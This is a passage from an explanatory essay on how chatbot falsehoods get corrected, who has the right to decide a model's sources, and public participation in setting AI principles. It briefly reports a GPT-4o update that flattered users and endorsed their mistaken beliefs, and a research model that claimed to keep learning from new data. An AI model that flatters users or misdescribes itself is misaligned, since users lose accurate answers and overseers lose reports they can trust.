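The signal *k* now produces *v*. But the output for any other name, with signal *m*, also shifts by (*v* − *Wk*) multiplied by *k*ᵀ*m*/(*k*ᵀ*k*). If that ratio is 0.3 for a man with a similar name, his associations shift by 30 percent of the correction. The full method reduces these side effects but does not rule them out. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) also reports that edited models often fail to update related facts. A model might stop calling Holmen a murderer when asked about him, yet still name him when asked about Norwegian murder cases.

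In practice, therefore, rectification usually means changing what users see. The developer can have the model search the web, train it further on correct answers, or filter its output. For Holmen, this is most of what matters, because his neighbours see only ChatGPT's answers. But noyb has a point, because the false story could return when search is off or when a business builds a product on the same model. A regulator could require the developer to test the correction in those settings too.

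A filter that blocks a person's name stops a model from repeating a falsehood about them, but it also blocks accurate answers about them and everyone else who shares the name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT produced the false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. Another was David Mayer, a name OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

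### Buttons, forms and incident reports

Most chatbots have a thumbs-down button for reporting a bad answer. It gives the developer data, but the user normally gets no decision and no reasons. People may press it because an answer is false or because it is true but unwelcome, and training on these ratings can make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and endorse their mistaken beliefs. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

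OpenAI's account of that failure and xAI's explanations of Grok's behaviour in 2025 are examples of published incident reports. Such reports help outsiders understand a fault that affects many users, but they rarely help someone trying to get a single false claim fixed, who has to use a correction form. OpenAI lets people request a correction under its privacy policy, but warns that this may not be technically possible in every case and offers to remove their information from ChatGPT's output instead.

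The Munich case has the best-documented response to such a request. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers used its online form. A similar overview was still appearing on 10 February, and Google asked for more information on 24 February. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. In the other cases, Wolf River's managers tried Google's correction tools without success, and the overview about MacIsaac disappeared, though he says Google never contacted him or apologised.

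These cases can't show how often developers respond well, because people whose complaints succeed have no reason to sue. Someone could measure this by reporting 100 known errors, leaving 100 similar ones unreported, and comparing the two groups a month later. The unreported group is needed because answers change even when nobody reports an error. LG München I rightly refused to treat the disappearance of the false text as proof that it wouldn't return. If a claim still appears in 1 percent of answers, 100 checks have a 37 percent chance of missing it, and 300 checks still have about a 5 percent chance.

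### A complaint about the crime figures

None of these procedures would help much with a complaint about slanted sources. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, find that existing ways to challenge AI outputs mostly serve people with individual grievances. They propose public contestability, which would let groups challenge a company's decisions on behalf of the public. This requires that people can organise, that power is divided among bodies that check one another, and that critics have information that doesn't come only from the company.

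Cohen and Suzor set out conditions for institutions, not a complaints procedure, but one can test their proposal by following a complaint through the ordinary steps of notice, reasons, review and remedy. Suppose a charity for crime victims finds that a chatbot answers the question about violent crime between 2020 and 2023 using only the FBI's figures.

The charity submits 50 of the model's answers, 47 of which leave out the victim survey. Cohen and Suzor want objective criteria for which groups may take part, so that the developer can't hear only from groups it invites. The charity can count the omissions without inside access, but it would need an auditor's findings to learn whether a rater guideline, an answer key or a search ranking caused them.

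The developer has a month to publish its rule and the reason for it, or admit that it has none. When a social network removes someone's post, European law already gives that person a right to reasons and an appeal. Those rules apply to services that host users' posts, so they probably don't cover ChatGPT's answers, even though the European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

A review panel would hear both sides and decide whether an answer that omits the survey misleads people who ask, not whether crime rose. It would include a crime statistician and nobody who wrote the rule. Cohen and Suzor stress that people in this role need protection from arbitrary dismissal, because technology companies have repeatedly dissolved or ignored their ethics boards. They also suggest letting panel members publish dissents.

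If the charity wins, the developer adds the survey to its reference answers and guidelines, then publishes a new test of 50 answers. If the charity had instead demanded that the survey replace the FBI's count, the panel should have refused, because both measures are sound.

A company with hundreds of millions of users couldn't follow the full procedure, including a hearing, for every disputed answer. It could reserve that procedure for complaints that show a pattern on a subject of public importance, and correct simple errors, such as a wrong ballot deadline, without a hearing.

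### Whether organised groups would take over

A police union or an oil company can pay staff to file complaints all year, while most chatbot users would gain too little from a better answer about crime to file even one. Cohen and Suzor cite research finding that well-connected groups of citizens learned to exploit the rules of Decide Madrid and vTaiwan, two online consultation systems. But they argue that groups will coordinate whether or not a procedure recognises them, and that hidden influence is the greater problem.

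Starbuck's dispute with Meta supports their reply. He sued over a false statement about himself, and the private settlement made him an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. A complaint about his own reputation thus gave him influence over how a model treats politics. His advice may be good, but people who disagree with him got no comparable role and no public chance to answer.

An open procedure could limit capture by treating 10,000 identical letters as one argument, making complainants disclose their funding and letting opponents respond before a decision. Money would still help, since a rich group can commission more research. A persistent campaign might also win a concession that the evidence doesn't justify. Opponents of vaccination, for instance, might get a model to present the claim that vaccines cause autism as open to debate, even if they couldn't get it to endorse the claim.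 The panel would therefore need the power to reject a complaint outright and to refuse to reopen it without new evidence. A police union that wanted the victim survey removed would have to show what was wrong with the survey, however many members the union had.

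## What would give anyone the right to decide?

A panel that hears complaints about a chatbot's sources could overrule both the developer and a police union. Its members might be fair and well informed, but that alone doesn't explain why millions of users should have to accept their ruling. Legitimacy is the right to make such decisions for other people, and a panel can have it even when its decision is wrong.

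### Correct decisions and legitimate ones

Having the right to decide is different from being correct. Suppose a hacker breaks into Google's systems and corrects the wrong postal-ballot deadline that Gemini gave voters in Pennsylvania. The new date is right and helps people, but the hacker had no right to change it. If a jury follows every rule and convicts an innocent man, the court had the right to try him, and officials have some duty to respect the verdict until an appeal overturns it, even though the verdict doesn't make him guilty.

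A developer, panel or parliament can decide which measure a model uses when someone asks whether US violent crime rose between 2020 and 2023, but it can't decide whether crime actually rose. The FBI's count and the victim survey are both defensible measures, so accuracy alone can't determine who should choose between them.

Some scholars, including Abiri (2026) in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, use "legitimacy" in another sense, to mean the widespread belief among people subject to power that its holders exercise it rightfully. That belief matters because people cooperate more readily with rules they think proper, and Abiri warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could provoke a crisis if people lacked it. But people can accept power that they should reject. Abiri cites Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), who found that Chinese respondents saw even online censorship as more legitimate when it took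 an orderly legal form, without any guarantee of rights or independent courts. A theory of who has the right to decide has to explain when people's acceptance is justified.

### Consent and market choice

Consent is the most familiar justification. A user who accepts a chatbot's terms has arguably agreed to the developer's choice of sources, and she can switch to a rival if she dislikes it. David Hume mocked a similar argument about governments in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), comparing their subjects to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep who must obey the captain or jump into the sea. A user can leave a chatbot much more easily, but she hasn't agreed to its sources if she doesn't know, for example, that the model uses the FBI's count over others.

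A notice beside the figure would solve this problem for the person asking, but not for other people affected by the answer. Someone who reads that violent crime fell may vote to cut funding for a shelter, and the assault victims who need it never consented to the choice of figure. Markets also give more influence to bigger customers. A company that buys a million answers a day can press a developer to change a default far more effectively than a retired teacher can.

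### Expertise

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that one person has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons she already has by following the first than by relying on her own judgement. For example, someone who judges crime by the evening news would do better to follow a criminologist. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, which may include choosing whom to vote for.

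A person who needs an expert can seldom judge the expert's work directly. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of indirect evidence: how well the experts argue, how many other experts agree, what those who assess experts think of them, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before. Goldman thought this track record might be the most useful. Official status is weaker evidence, as the CDC's changed statement about vaccines and autism shows.

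Criminologists know what each crime series measures, but not which one a particular user has in mind. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the step from knowing better to having the right to rule. His reply to the would-be ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The objection is weaker against a criminologist who only advises than against one whose preferred series becomes everyone's only answer.

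Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, help explain why experts have a stronger claim to authority over facts than over values. If we knew which values were right, we could justify building them into a model on that basis. But we don't know, and we aren't certain that such questions have a single answer. They call this a "justificatory gap", which supporters of democracy hope to fill by giving everyone affected a say.

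The argument concerns values, but it suggests a test for facts. There is no gap when the evidence settles the matter, so a developer doesn't need a vote to let its model say that Texas has the death penalty. The gap is small for the crime question. Both series are public and experts can report each one correctly, so the gap appears only when someone has to choose a series for a one-word answer.

### Fair treatment and public reasons

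Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to find the "true" moral principles. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he and Geoff Keeling add that making a model follow its user's intentions, or making it "helpful, honest and harmless", leaves too much undecided and gives the people it affects no adequate justification. They would instead align models with principles produced by fair processes.

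Several people have a stake in the rule about the FBI's count. The count leaves out a woman who never reported her assault. A police chief may object to a survey that includes crimes his officers never heard about, and a family choosing where to live may care about both figures. A fair process would look for a rule that each could accept without adopting the others' priorities. An obvious candidate is to report both the FBI's count and the survey's estimate.

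Treating people fairly doesn't require giving their claims equal weight. Someone who believes that both agencies invented their figures deserves to be heard and given a reason, but the model shouldn't present that belief as a third estimate. Gabriel's contrast between fair principles and true ones therefore needs care when applied to factual questions, because a fair process can choose between two accurate measures but can't make up for a lack of evidence.

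The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine whether those who hold power over them exercise it legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful therefore have to explain their decisions to the community as a whole, as well as to anyone who complains. In a related argument in the journal *Daedalus* in 2022, Gabriel held that AI systems must meet a standard of public justification when they help run a society's basic institutions.

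Lazar's duty would require a developer to publish and explain its FBI rule. Abiri suggests a workable version for systems too complex to explain output by output, with stable public principles, short statements of reasons and a way to have a decision reconsidered. An explanation lets people check whether the developer has the authority to decide, but it doesn't create that authority. A dictator could explain a decree clearly and honestly and still have no right to issue it.

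### Public authorship

Abiri (2024) argues in *Public Constitutional AI* that AI companies' rules lack legitimacy because no political community wrote them. He credits Anthropic's published constitution with making a model's principles open to debate, but objects that a company wrote it for humanity in general, so no particular public can regard it as its own. He makes the same objection to the Oversight Board, the court-like body that Facebook set up to review its decisions about posts. Fair hearings can improve how Facebook uses its power over speech, but they don't justify its having that power.

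Abiri would have each country adopt a constitution for all leading models that operate there. After a campaign of public education, people would propose ideas at hearings and online. A smaller group of experts, officials and representatives would draft the text in private so that they could bargain candidly. Voters or an elected body would then decide whether to ratify it. He presents the plan as a thought experiment and assumes that training a model on a written constitution works as the method's developers claim.

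A constitution of this kind would be unlikely to mention crime statistics. Even if it said "present official evidence fairly", someone would still have to decide whether that requires including the victim survey. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that in a substantial share of preference-labelling data, the stated principles conflict or don't favour either answer. If the developer's staff settle those cases, the company regains much of the authority that the public claimed at ratification. Abiri considers a role for courts, but acknowledges that developers can't keep retraining released models after each ruling.

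His plan also depends on what a majority will ratify. A public could adopt a constitution that required models to use only police figures, and sincerely believe this was right. The rule might then be legitimate in Abiri's sociological sense, even though it would stop models from giving a sound measure to anyone who asked.

### Procedures that tend to be right

Estlund's own theory is that a democratic procedure gains authority partly because it tends to produce better decisions than chance, and that it keeps this authority when a particular decision is wrong, as a jury does. The theory tries not to rely on fairness or correctness alone. Tossing a coin between the FBI and the survey would be fair, but the result would have nothing to do with the evidence. If only correct decisions had authority, anyone who thought a ruling mistaken would see no reason to respect it.

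He adds that the case for a procedure must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. This requirement rules out government by a list of wise people, because reasonable citizens will disagree about who belongs on the list. It also allows a procedure that isn't the most accurate imaginable, as long as no more accurate one would pass the same test.

A panel that reviews a model's answers about crime would therefore have to show that it tends to judge evidence well. One could test it on 100 old disputes that later evidence settled, without revealing the outcomes. If it got 80 right, its true success rate would probably be between about 71 and 87 percent, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. But no later evidence will settle which of two sound measures a one-word answer should use, so the test would show little about how well the panel makes that choice.

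A panel's voting method can also determine its answer. Suppose three members agree that a plain "yes" is justified only if the survey measures what people are asking about and its 2020 data are sound enough.

| Panel member | Does the survey measure what people are asking about? | Are its 2020 data sound enough? | Should the answer be "yes"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
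| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule that treats all members and all questions alike can always avoid such contradictions. The panel has to vote on either the premises, which gives "yes", or the conclusion, which gives "no". Lazar's duty of explanation favours voting on the premises, because the panel can then publish reasons that a majority accepts.

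### The case against democratising AI

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher of public policy, makes five objections to wider public participation in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). The first is that the call for participation doesn't answer a genuine demand for legitimation. A state has to justify itself because it can force people to obey, whereas a user can ignore ChatGPT. Steingrüber and Baum leave open whether a developer's choices about its model can coerce users at all. Lazar and Abiri would reply that a company has power over people if it largely determines what they can find out, even if it threatens nobody. This reply is good when users can't see a default, but less convincing when the chatbot states the default openly and lets them change it.

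His second objection is that participation duplicates the work of legislatures, agencies and courts. Abiri partly agrees, since he would have legislatures and agencies adopt many of the rules. But for now there isn't much to duplicate, because existing institutions have paid little attention to fact anchors.

Participation is also burdensome, and Himmelreich argues that this burden leads to injustice. If 100 citizens spent an hour on each of 5,000 disputed sourcing rules, they would use 500,000 hours, or about 240 years of full-time work. People with spare time and money would find it easiest to take part. Selecting participants at random and paying them would reduce this bias, but not the number of hours needed. Abiri would therefore reserve public authorship for systems with serious effects on speech, opportunities or legal decisions, and ask only that the rules be published for other systems.

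Himmelreich's remaining two objections are about what participation overlooks. He thinks it is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own, since participants may neglect people and issues that aren't in front of them. A panel of chatbot users might choose shorter answers about crime without thinking of victims who never use a chatbot. He also argues that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt calls for it. A badly paid rater needs a better contract more than a vote on a constitution. Himmelreich would make the agencies that already govern on the public's behalf more democratic, which would at least put bodies with legal duties and permanent staff in charge.

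Another objection is that majority belief doesn't make a claim true. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want collective input at every stage of development, including decisions about labels and how far to trust the sources behind them. They propose to study these decisions with social choice theory, the mathematics of combining people's preferences. But if 60 percent of the public distrusts the victim survey, a developer can infer very little from that about whether the survey is reliable.

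Bachmann and colleagues' toolbox offers a partial answer in epistemic voting, which treats votes as evidence about a correct answer. Steingrüber and Baum note that experts can use the same mathematics. A vote among criminologists would probably be better evidence about sampling errors than a public vote. The public has a better claim to decide what a crime figure is for, such as warning residents, judging the police or planning services for victims. A developer would have to ask the two groups different questions, and somebody would have to decide which group answers which. Bachmann and colleagues suggest a deliberative council with expert advisers for the related problem of how much weight each group's preferences should get, but they don't explain who would appoint it.

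### A floor that no vote can lower

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) reject popular preference as the main target for AI. They point out that people in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children have been vaccinated, and that people often reward answers that agree with them. A model that learned from such reactions would repeat popular mistakes, even though the same people say they want accuracy. Kazeev and Phan also doubt that aggregated preferences are democratic in practice, because they come from whichever raters a developer could afford.

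They propose a "non-negotiable floor" and describe it as a problem of constrained optimisation. The model should solve the user's problem as competently as possible within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It can't be a little dishonest to get a better result. If no useful answer stays within the limits, the model should refuse. Above the floor, it may adapt to local customs and to value disagreements that no external evidence can settle.

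The constraints can conflict when a law keeps a model from telling the truth. Kazeev and Phan distinguish a duty to leave something out from a duty to state something false. Their example of a duty to leave something out is the European "right to be forgotten", which can require search engines to remove some results about a person. They think developers should comply, read the law as narrowly as possible and disclose its effect beside the answer. If the law forbids that notice, they think the developer should publish a general description of the legal limits on its model.

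Suppose a government banned chatbots from mentioning the victim survey. Under this approach, the model could give the FBI's figure and explain that the law prevented it from giving another. If the government ordered it to say, falsely, that every official measure fell, the model should refuse to discuss the subject if the law allowed silence. If it didn't, no answer would satisfy the floor. Kazeev and Phan conclude that the developer must then obey or leave the market. They say that companies have done both but don't say which is better. Leaving would keep the developer from asserting a falsehood, but it could also deprive people in that country of accurate answers on every other subject.

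Kazeev and Phan also consider the objection that their floor reflects one culture, that of the Western Enlightenment. They accept that their defence belongs to a tradition, but reply that accuracy and honesty can be tested externally. An accurate claim matches reality, and an honest one matches what the model represents as true, whatever a population prefers. This reply works well against a majority that wants a false crime rate, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two accurate rates or settle who runs the tests. They point to existing benchmarks, audits and safety institutes, but nobody elected the people who run them, and the benchmarks' answer keys contain disputed choices too. They would at least publish each version of the floor with its reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it.

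### Letting people choose for themselves

If nobody has a clear right to decide for everyone, society could rely on many competing models instead of a single decision. One company's mistake or bias would then reach fewer people, and a government would find it harder to control every model. This works only to the extent that the models are independent, but rival chatbots often share sources.

A developer could also let users choose their sources. Someone who trusts police records could select the FBI's count, and nobody would have imposed it on her. But the developer would still choose the options and the default, and many people never change a setting. User choice also works badly when others bear the consequences, such as the child of a parent who selects an anti-vaccine website as a medical authority.

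A roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues (2024), which Kazeev and Phan describe, covers two other approaches within a single model. The model can present the range of reasonable views in one answer, or it can give each view as often as people in the population hold it. The second approach is a poor way to handle facts. If a model answered the crime question from the FBI's count 70 percent of the time and from the survey 30 percent of the time, two people who asked it would get different answers 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and neither would learn that there were two measures.

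An answer that reports both measures avoids this and works well for the crime question. But someone has to decide which disagreements are reasonable enough to report. Kazeev and Phan use external evidence to draw that line, and accept that people may dispute exactly where it falls.

Reporting disagreement also fails when people need one shared figure. The federal Justice Assistance Grant programme gives states money for policing and courts under a formula based half on population and half on the FBI's count of violent crime. States couldn't each choose the measure that paid them more. Congress picked one for this purpose, and a model explaining the grants should use it, whatever measure the user prefers. That choice doesn't give Congress the authority to declare the FBI's count the whole truth about crime, and the same model can report both measures when someone asks how safe the country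 has become.

### Where the theories meet, and where they part

Several of these theories support publishing the rule and the reason for it. Without publication, users can't consent to the rule, and citizens can't check who has power over them (Lazar) or tell whether a procedure is any good (Estlund). Kazeev and Phan want publication so that critics can contest the floor. The theories give similar support to letting affected people challenge a rule and get a reasoned answer, preferably from someone who didn't write it. None of them gives a good reason to let the winner of a vote have a model state a claim as true when the evidence shows it is false.

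Theories of legitimacy differ on whether a company that meets these conditions may write the rules. If legitimacy rests on market choice, a visible default that users can easily leave may be enough. Abiri would say that the company still lacks authority over the public. Under Estlund's theory, experts may advise, but knowing more does not by itself entitle them to rule. Under Raz's, a well-informed agency might be entitled to decide technical questions without a vote.

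Theories that rely on a public must also specify which public. Abiri doubts that people everywhere would recognise a single global settlement, and suggests a common set of rules with local additions. This could work for crime statistics, since each country has its own. It is harder to apply to whether Kosovo is an independent state, because the publics in Serbia and Kosovo might ratify different answers, and neither vote would bind a student in Brazil who asks the same model.

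## Has public participation changed any model?

Public participation has changed leading models a little. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people how a chatbot should behave. The clearest results are one sentence in the principles Anthropic used to train a version of Claude and some new wording in OpenAI's Model Spec. Each company kept the final say, and neither asked the public to choose between sources.

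### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public control of technology, had members of the public write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two organizations recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. To avoid junk answers, they accepted only people who had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it, which left out Americans who weren't following the subject.

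Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which the researchers kept 275. Most of the others were duplicate, nonsensical, abusive or off-topic. The researchers also dropped requests that new principles couldn't satisfy, including one about where a model gets its facts, which was for the AI to keep up with current events.

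A simple majority vote would let a large group outvote a small one every time. Polis therefore sorts participants into groups that vote alike and gives each statement a consensus score, which is the product over all groups *g* of

(*A*_*g* + 1)/(*N*_*g* + 2),

where *N*_*g* is the number of people in the group who voted on the statement and *A*_*g* the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 matter when few people have voted. If only two members of a group vote and both agree, the group counts as 3/4, not 1.

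The table compares two statements in a population split into groups of 900 and 100.

| Statement | Group of 900 | Group of 100 | Everyone | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% agree | 70% agree | 79% | (721/902) × (71/102) ≈ 0.56 |
| B | 95% agree | 40% agree | 89.5% | (856/902) × (41/102) ≈ 0.38 |

B wins the overall vote, but A wins the consensus score because most of the small group rejects B.

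Neither would have entered the public's constitution. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own principles. This put the cutoff score at 0.723. With two groups, a statement needed about 85 percent support in each, or higher support in one to offset lower support in the other. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", which is only partly fair because either group could keep a statement out. But the software found only two groups, so a minority spread across both had no separate protection.

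The public's 75 principles shared about half their ideas with Anthropic's, but put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Several were about facts. Under these, the model should prefer facts to opinions, acknowledge when a question has more than one correct answer, and encourage users to check other sources. None of the principles named a source. The researchers also contributed to the text. The principle against giving information without high confidence repeats one of 21 example statements they supplied, although participants' votes kept it in.

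### What the public's principles did to the answers

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their principles, one using principles from the public and the other using Anthropic's. Both did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3 percent for the public version and 72.4 for Anthropic's) and on school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters found Anthropic's version slightly more harmless, by 22 Elo points, which is equivalent to winning about 53 of every 100 comparisons.

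The two versions also answered some factual questions differently. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public version answered no and explained the evidence, while Anthropic's answered that it had no view on such controversial claims. Neither gave a judgment on climate change, but the public version added that scientists overwhelmingly agree it is real and human-caused. In these cases, ordinary people's wish for objectivity led to better answers than the company's caution.

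These examples are weak evidence about accuracy in general, because the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences and didn't count errors. In a contrary example, the public version was asked whether it could learn new things. It replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to get smarter with more data, while Anthropic's version correctly answered that its knowledge came from its initial training and didn't change with new experiences. Huang and colleagues connect the difference to a public principle that favours responses showing "learning from mistakes and improvement". Most people would find that principle harmless, but it may have made the model misdescribe itself.

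It is also unclear how closely the model followed its principles. When the researchers asked whether it agreed with the rule about high confidence, its answer supported accuracy but included a warning that withholding or qualifying uncertain information could limit transparency. They counted this as agreement, though the warning comes close to rejecting the rule. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The researchers also did not decide what should happen when principles conflict. One public principle is that information should reflect all sides and another is that answers should be grounded in facts, and these could conflict on a question about vaccines and autism.

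The public version was a research model, not a product. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3 describes the clause as a principle on disability rights, which concerns values rather than facts. Anthropic has since replaced the list of principles that included the clause with a much longer constitution, so outsiders can't tell whether it still affects Claude.

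### What OpenAI asked, and what it changed

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic decisions about AI, and said the results wouldn't bind it. One of the teams it chose, led by Andrew Konya, dealt more directly with questions of fact than most. It worked with members of the American public on policies for how a chatbot should answer questions about medical advice, vaccines and wars. The final policies received 75 to 81 percent support. OpenAI set up a team to continue this kind of research but didn't announce that it had trained a model on the policies.

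OpenAI also ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people before it revised the Model Spec in February 2025. It said the studies had informed some of the changes but didn't yet reflect broad perspectives.

A larger exercise followed that summer. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. All participants had to read English. OpenAI selected the prompts and had models write the answers.

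OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking use the Model Spec to rank the same answers as the participants, who didn't review the document themselves. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. This is weaker support for the Model Spec than it sounds because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model had already learned from data on human preferences and might agree with people for reasons unrelated to the text.

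Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Only the last is close to a question of fact. Someone who ranks a blunt rebuttal of astrology last may want a politer answer or may believe in astrology, and a developer should respond very differently to those two complaints.

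A researcher and a reasoning model each turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to the software vendor OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), one accepted change clarifies that the model may write political content for a broad audience about any politician or party. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass targeting. It postponed a popular proposal to allow erotica for adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the same three outcomes.

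All three concern what a model may produce, not what it should treat as true. The accepted change may not have altered any model's behaviour, since OpenAI uses "clarification" for new wording that fits its existing principles. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same political requests to models trained with the old wording and models trained with the new.

The most recent exercise came closer to addressing which sources a model should use. *CoVal*, by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), published criteria that participants in the 2025 survey had rated from −10 to 10 or written themselves. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained after cleaning. Participants wanted statistics from real trials and academic studies on whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, but the developer would still have to decide which studies to trust.

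The way ratings are combined can give one person a lot of influence. In the full version, each criterion that an answer meets adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 6, it adds 6 × 2 = 12 points. If one person writes "use only the FBI's figures" and rates it 10, nobody else can see or rate it, so it adds 10 × 1 = 10 points. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

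They then had 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, so the criteria capture some of what people want. Hitzig and colleagues offer the criteria for studying models and stress that they represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

### Can a crowd judge facts and sources?

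A developer could go further and have the public vote on which claims and outlets to trust, but the Polis score would be a poor way to count those votes. If most of a small group objects to a politeness rule, that is a reason against the rule, because they will have to live with it. But if statement B were "Vaccines don't cause autism", the small group's disbelief would lower the statement's score to 0.38 without changing the evidence. A misconception popular in both groups would pass easily.

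Votes can still be useful evidence, and crowds are fairly good at recognising unreliable outlets. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) asked 1,980 Americans to rate their trust in 60 news sites, some mainstream, some highly partisan and some known for false stories. With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, the crowd's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

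The crowd did much worse when the researchers counted only ratings from people who knew the site. Much of its apparent skill therefore came from distrusting unfamiliar names, which would also count against an excellent local newspaper that few people know. Telling a national broadcaster from a hoax site is also far easier than choosing between the FBI's count and the victim survey.

The evidence on single claims is more mixed. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Jennifer Allen and colleagues had 1,128 Americans rate 207 articles after reading only the headline and opening. Small, politically balanced groups agreed with fact-checkers about as closely as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. But in *Moderating with the Mob* (2021), William Godel and colleagues tested crowds on 135 popular articles within 72 hours of publication, and the crowds did worse than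 professional fact-checkers. People may find new stories harder to judge because they have had less chance to hear them confirmed or denied.

Community Notes, a feature of X, is the largest working example of crowd judgement. Users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes. X models each rating roughly as

rating = μ + *i*_*u* + *i*_*n* + *f*_*u* *f*_*n*,

where μ is the average rating and *i*_*u* is how generous the rater *u* tends to be. The product *f*_*u* *f*_*n* measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches that of the note *n*. What remains, *i*_*n*, is the note's appeal apart from its politics, and X's published rule was to show the note if this reached about 0.40. If only one side likes a note, the model puts that down to viewpoint and the note stays hidden.

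The notes that appear are often accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines for the medical journal *JAMA* and judged 97.5 percent entirely accurate. About half cited highly credible sources and 7 percent cited poor ones. But many accurate notes never appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has fought X in court, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which users had proposed accurate notes. In 74 percent of cases, X hadn't shown the note to all users.

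X can leave a post without a note while its users disagree, but a chatbot has to reply to the person who asked. If it waited for both sides to agree, it would have nothing to say about many of the questions on which people most need evidence. Crowd ratings could therefore help a developer screen out hoax sites, with experts checking unfamiliar sites, but they offer little help in choosing between two sound sources.

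### From advice to binding decisions

Ovadya and colleagues propose six "democracy levels" for how much power a company or government has handed over.

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone |
| 1 | The company, after hearing from the public |
| 2 | The public, unless the company vetoes or amends the decision under rules set beforehand |
| 3 | The public, with no veto over any feasible decision |
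| 4 | As at level 3, and certain events automatically start a public process |
| 5 | Public bodies, which also decide when and how to hold such processes |

They put Anthropic's exercise arguably at level 1, along with Meta's Community Forums, in which representative groups discuss AI policy. OpenAI's 2025 survey belongs there too, and the company's own *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a feedback mechanism. The 2023 grants and the 2026 criteria have had less visible effect, so they fall between levels 0 and 1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts, but it wasn't designed to represent the public, so a body can have a lot of power without being very democratic.

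Critics call participation without power tokenism. Sherry Arnstein applied the word to consultation in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), a study of American city planning, and by her standard all the developers' exercises are tokenism. Anthropic's instructions promised participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", which is barely true, on the strength of one clause in a released model. OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with participants, so nobody could say whether it had understood them. Bachmann and colleagues also want the public to help decide whether a company should build a system for a given use at all, and neither exercise dealt with anything close to that question.

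For *Going public* (2023), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners and experts about participation in commercial AI labs. They found that participation was expensive and scattered across teams, and that companies had little incentive to be open about it. This suggests that companies may run small exercises as much because of weak incentives as because of bad faith. OpenAI also published its data and explained its refusals, which a company interested only in publicity could have avoided.

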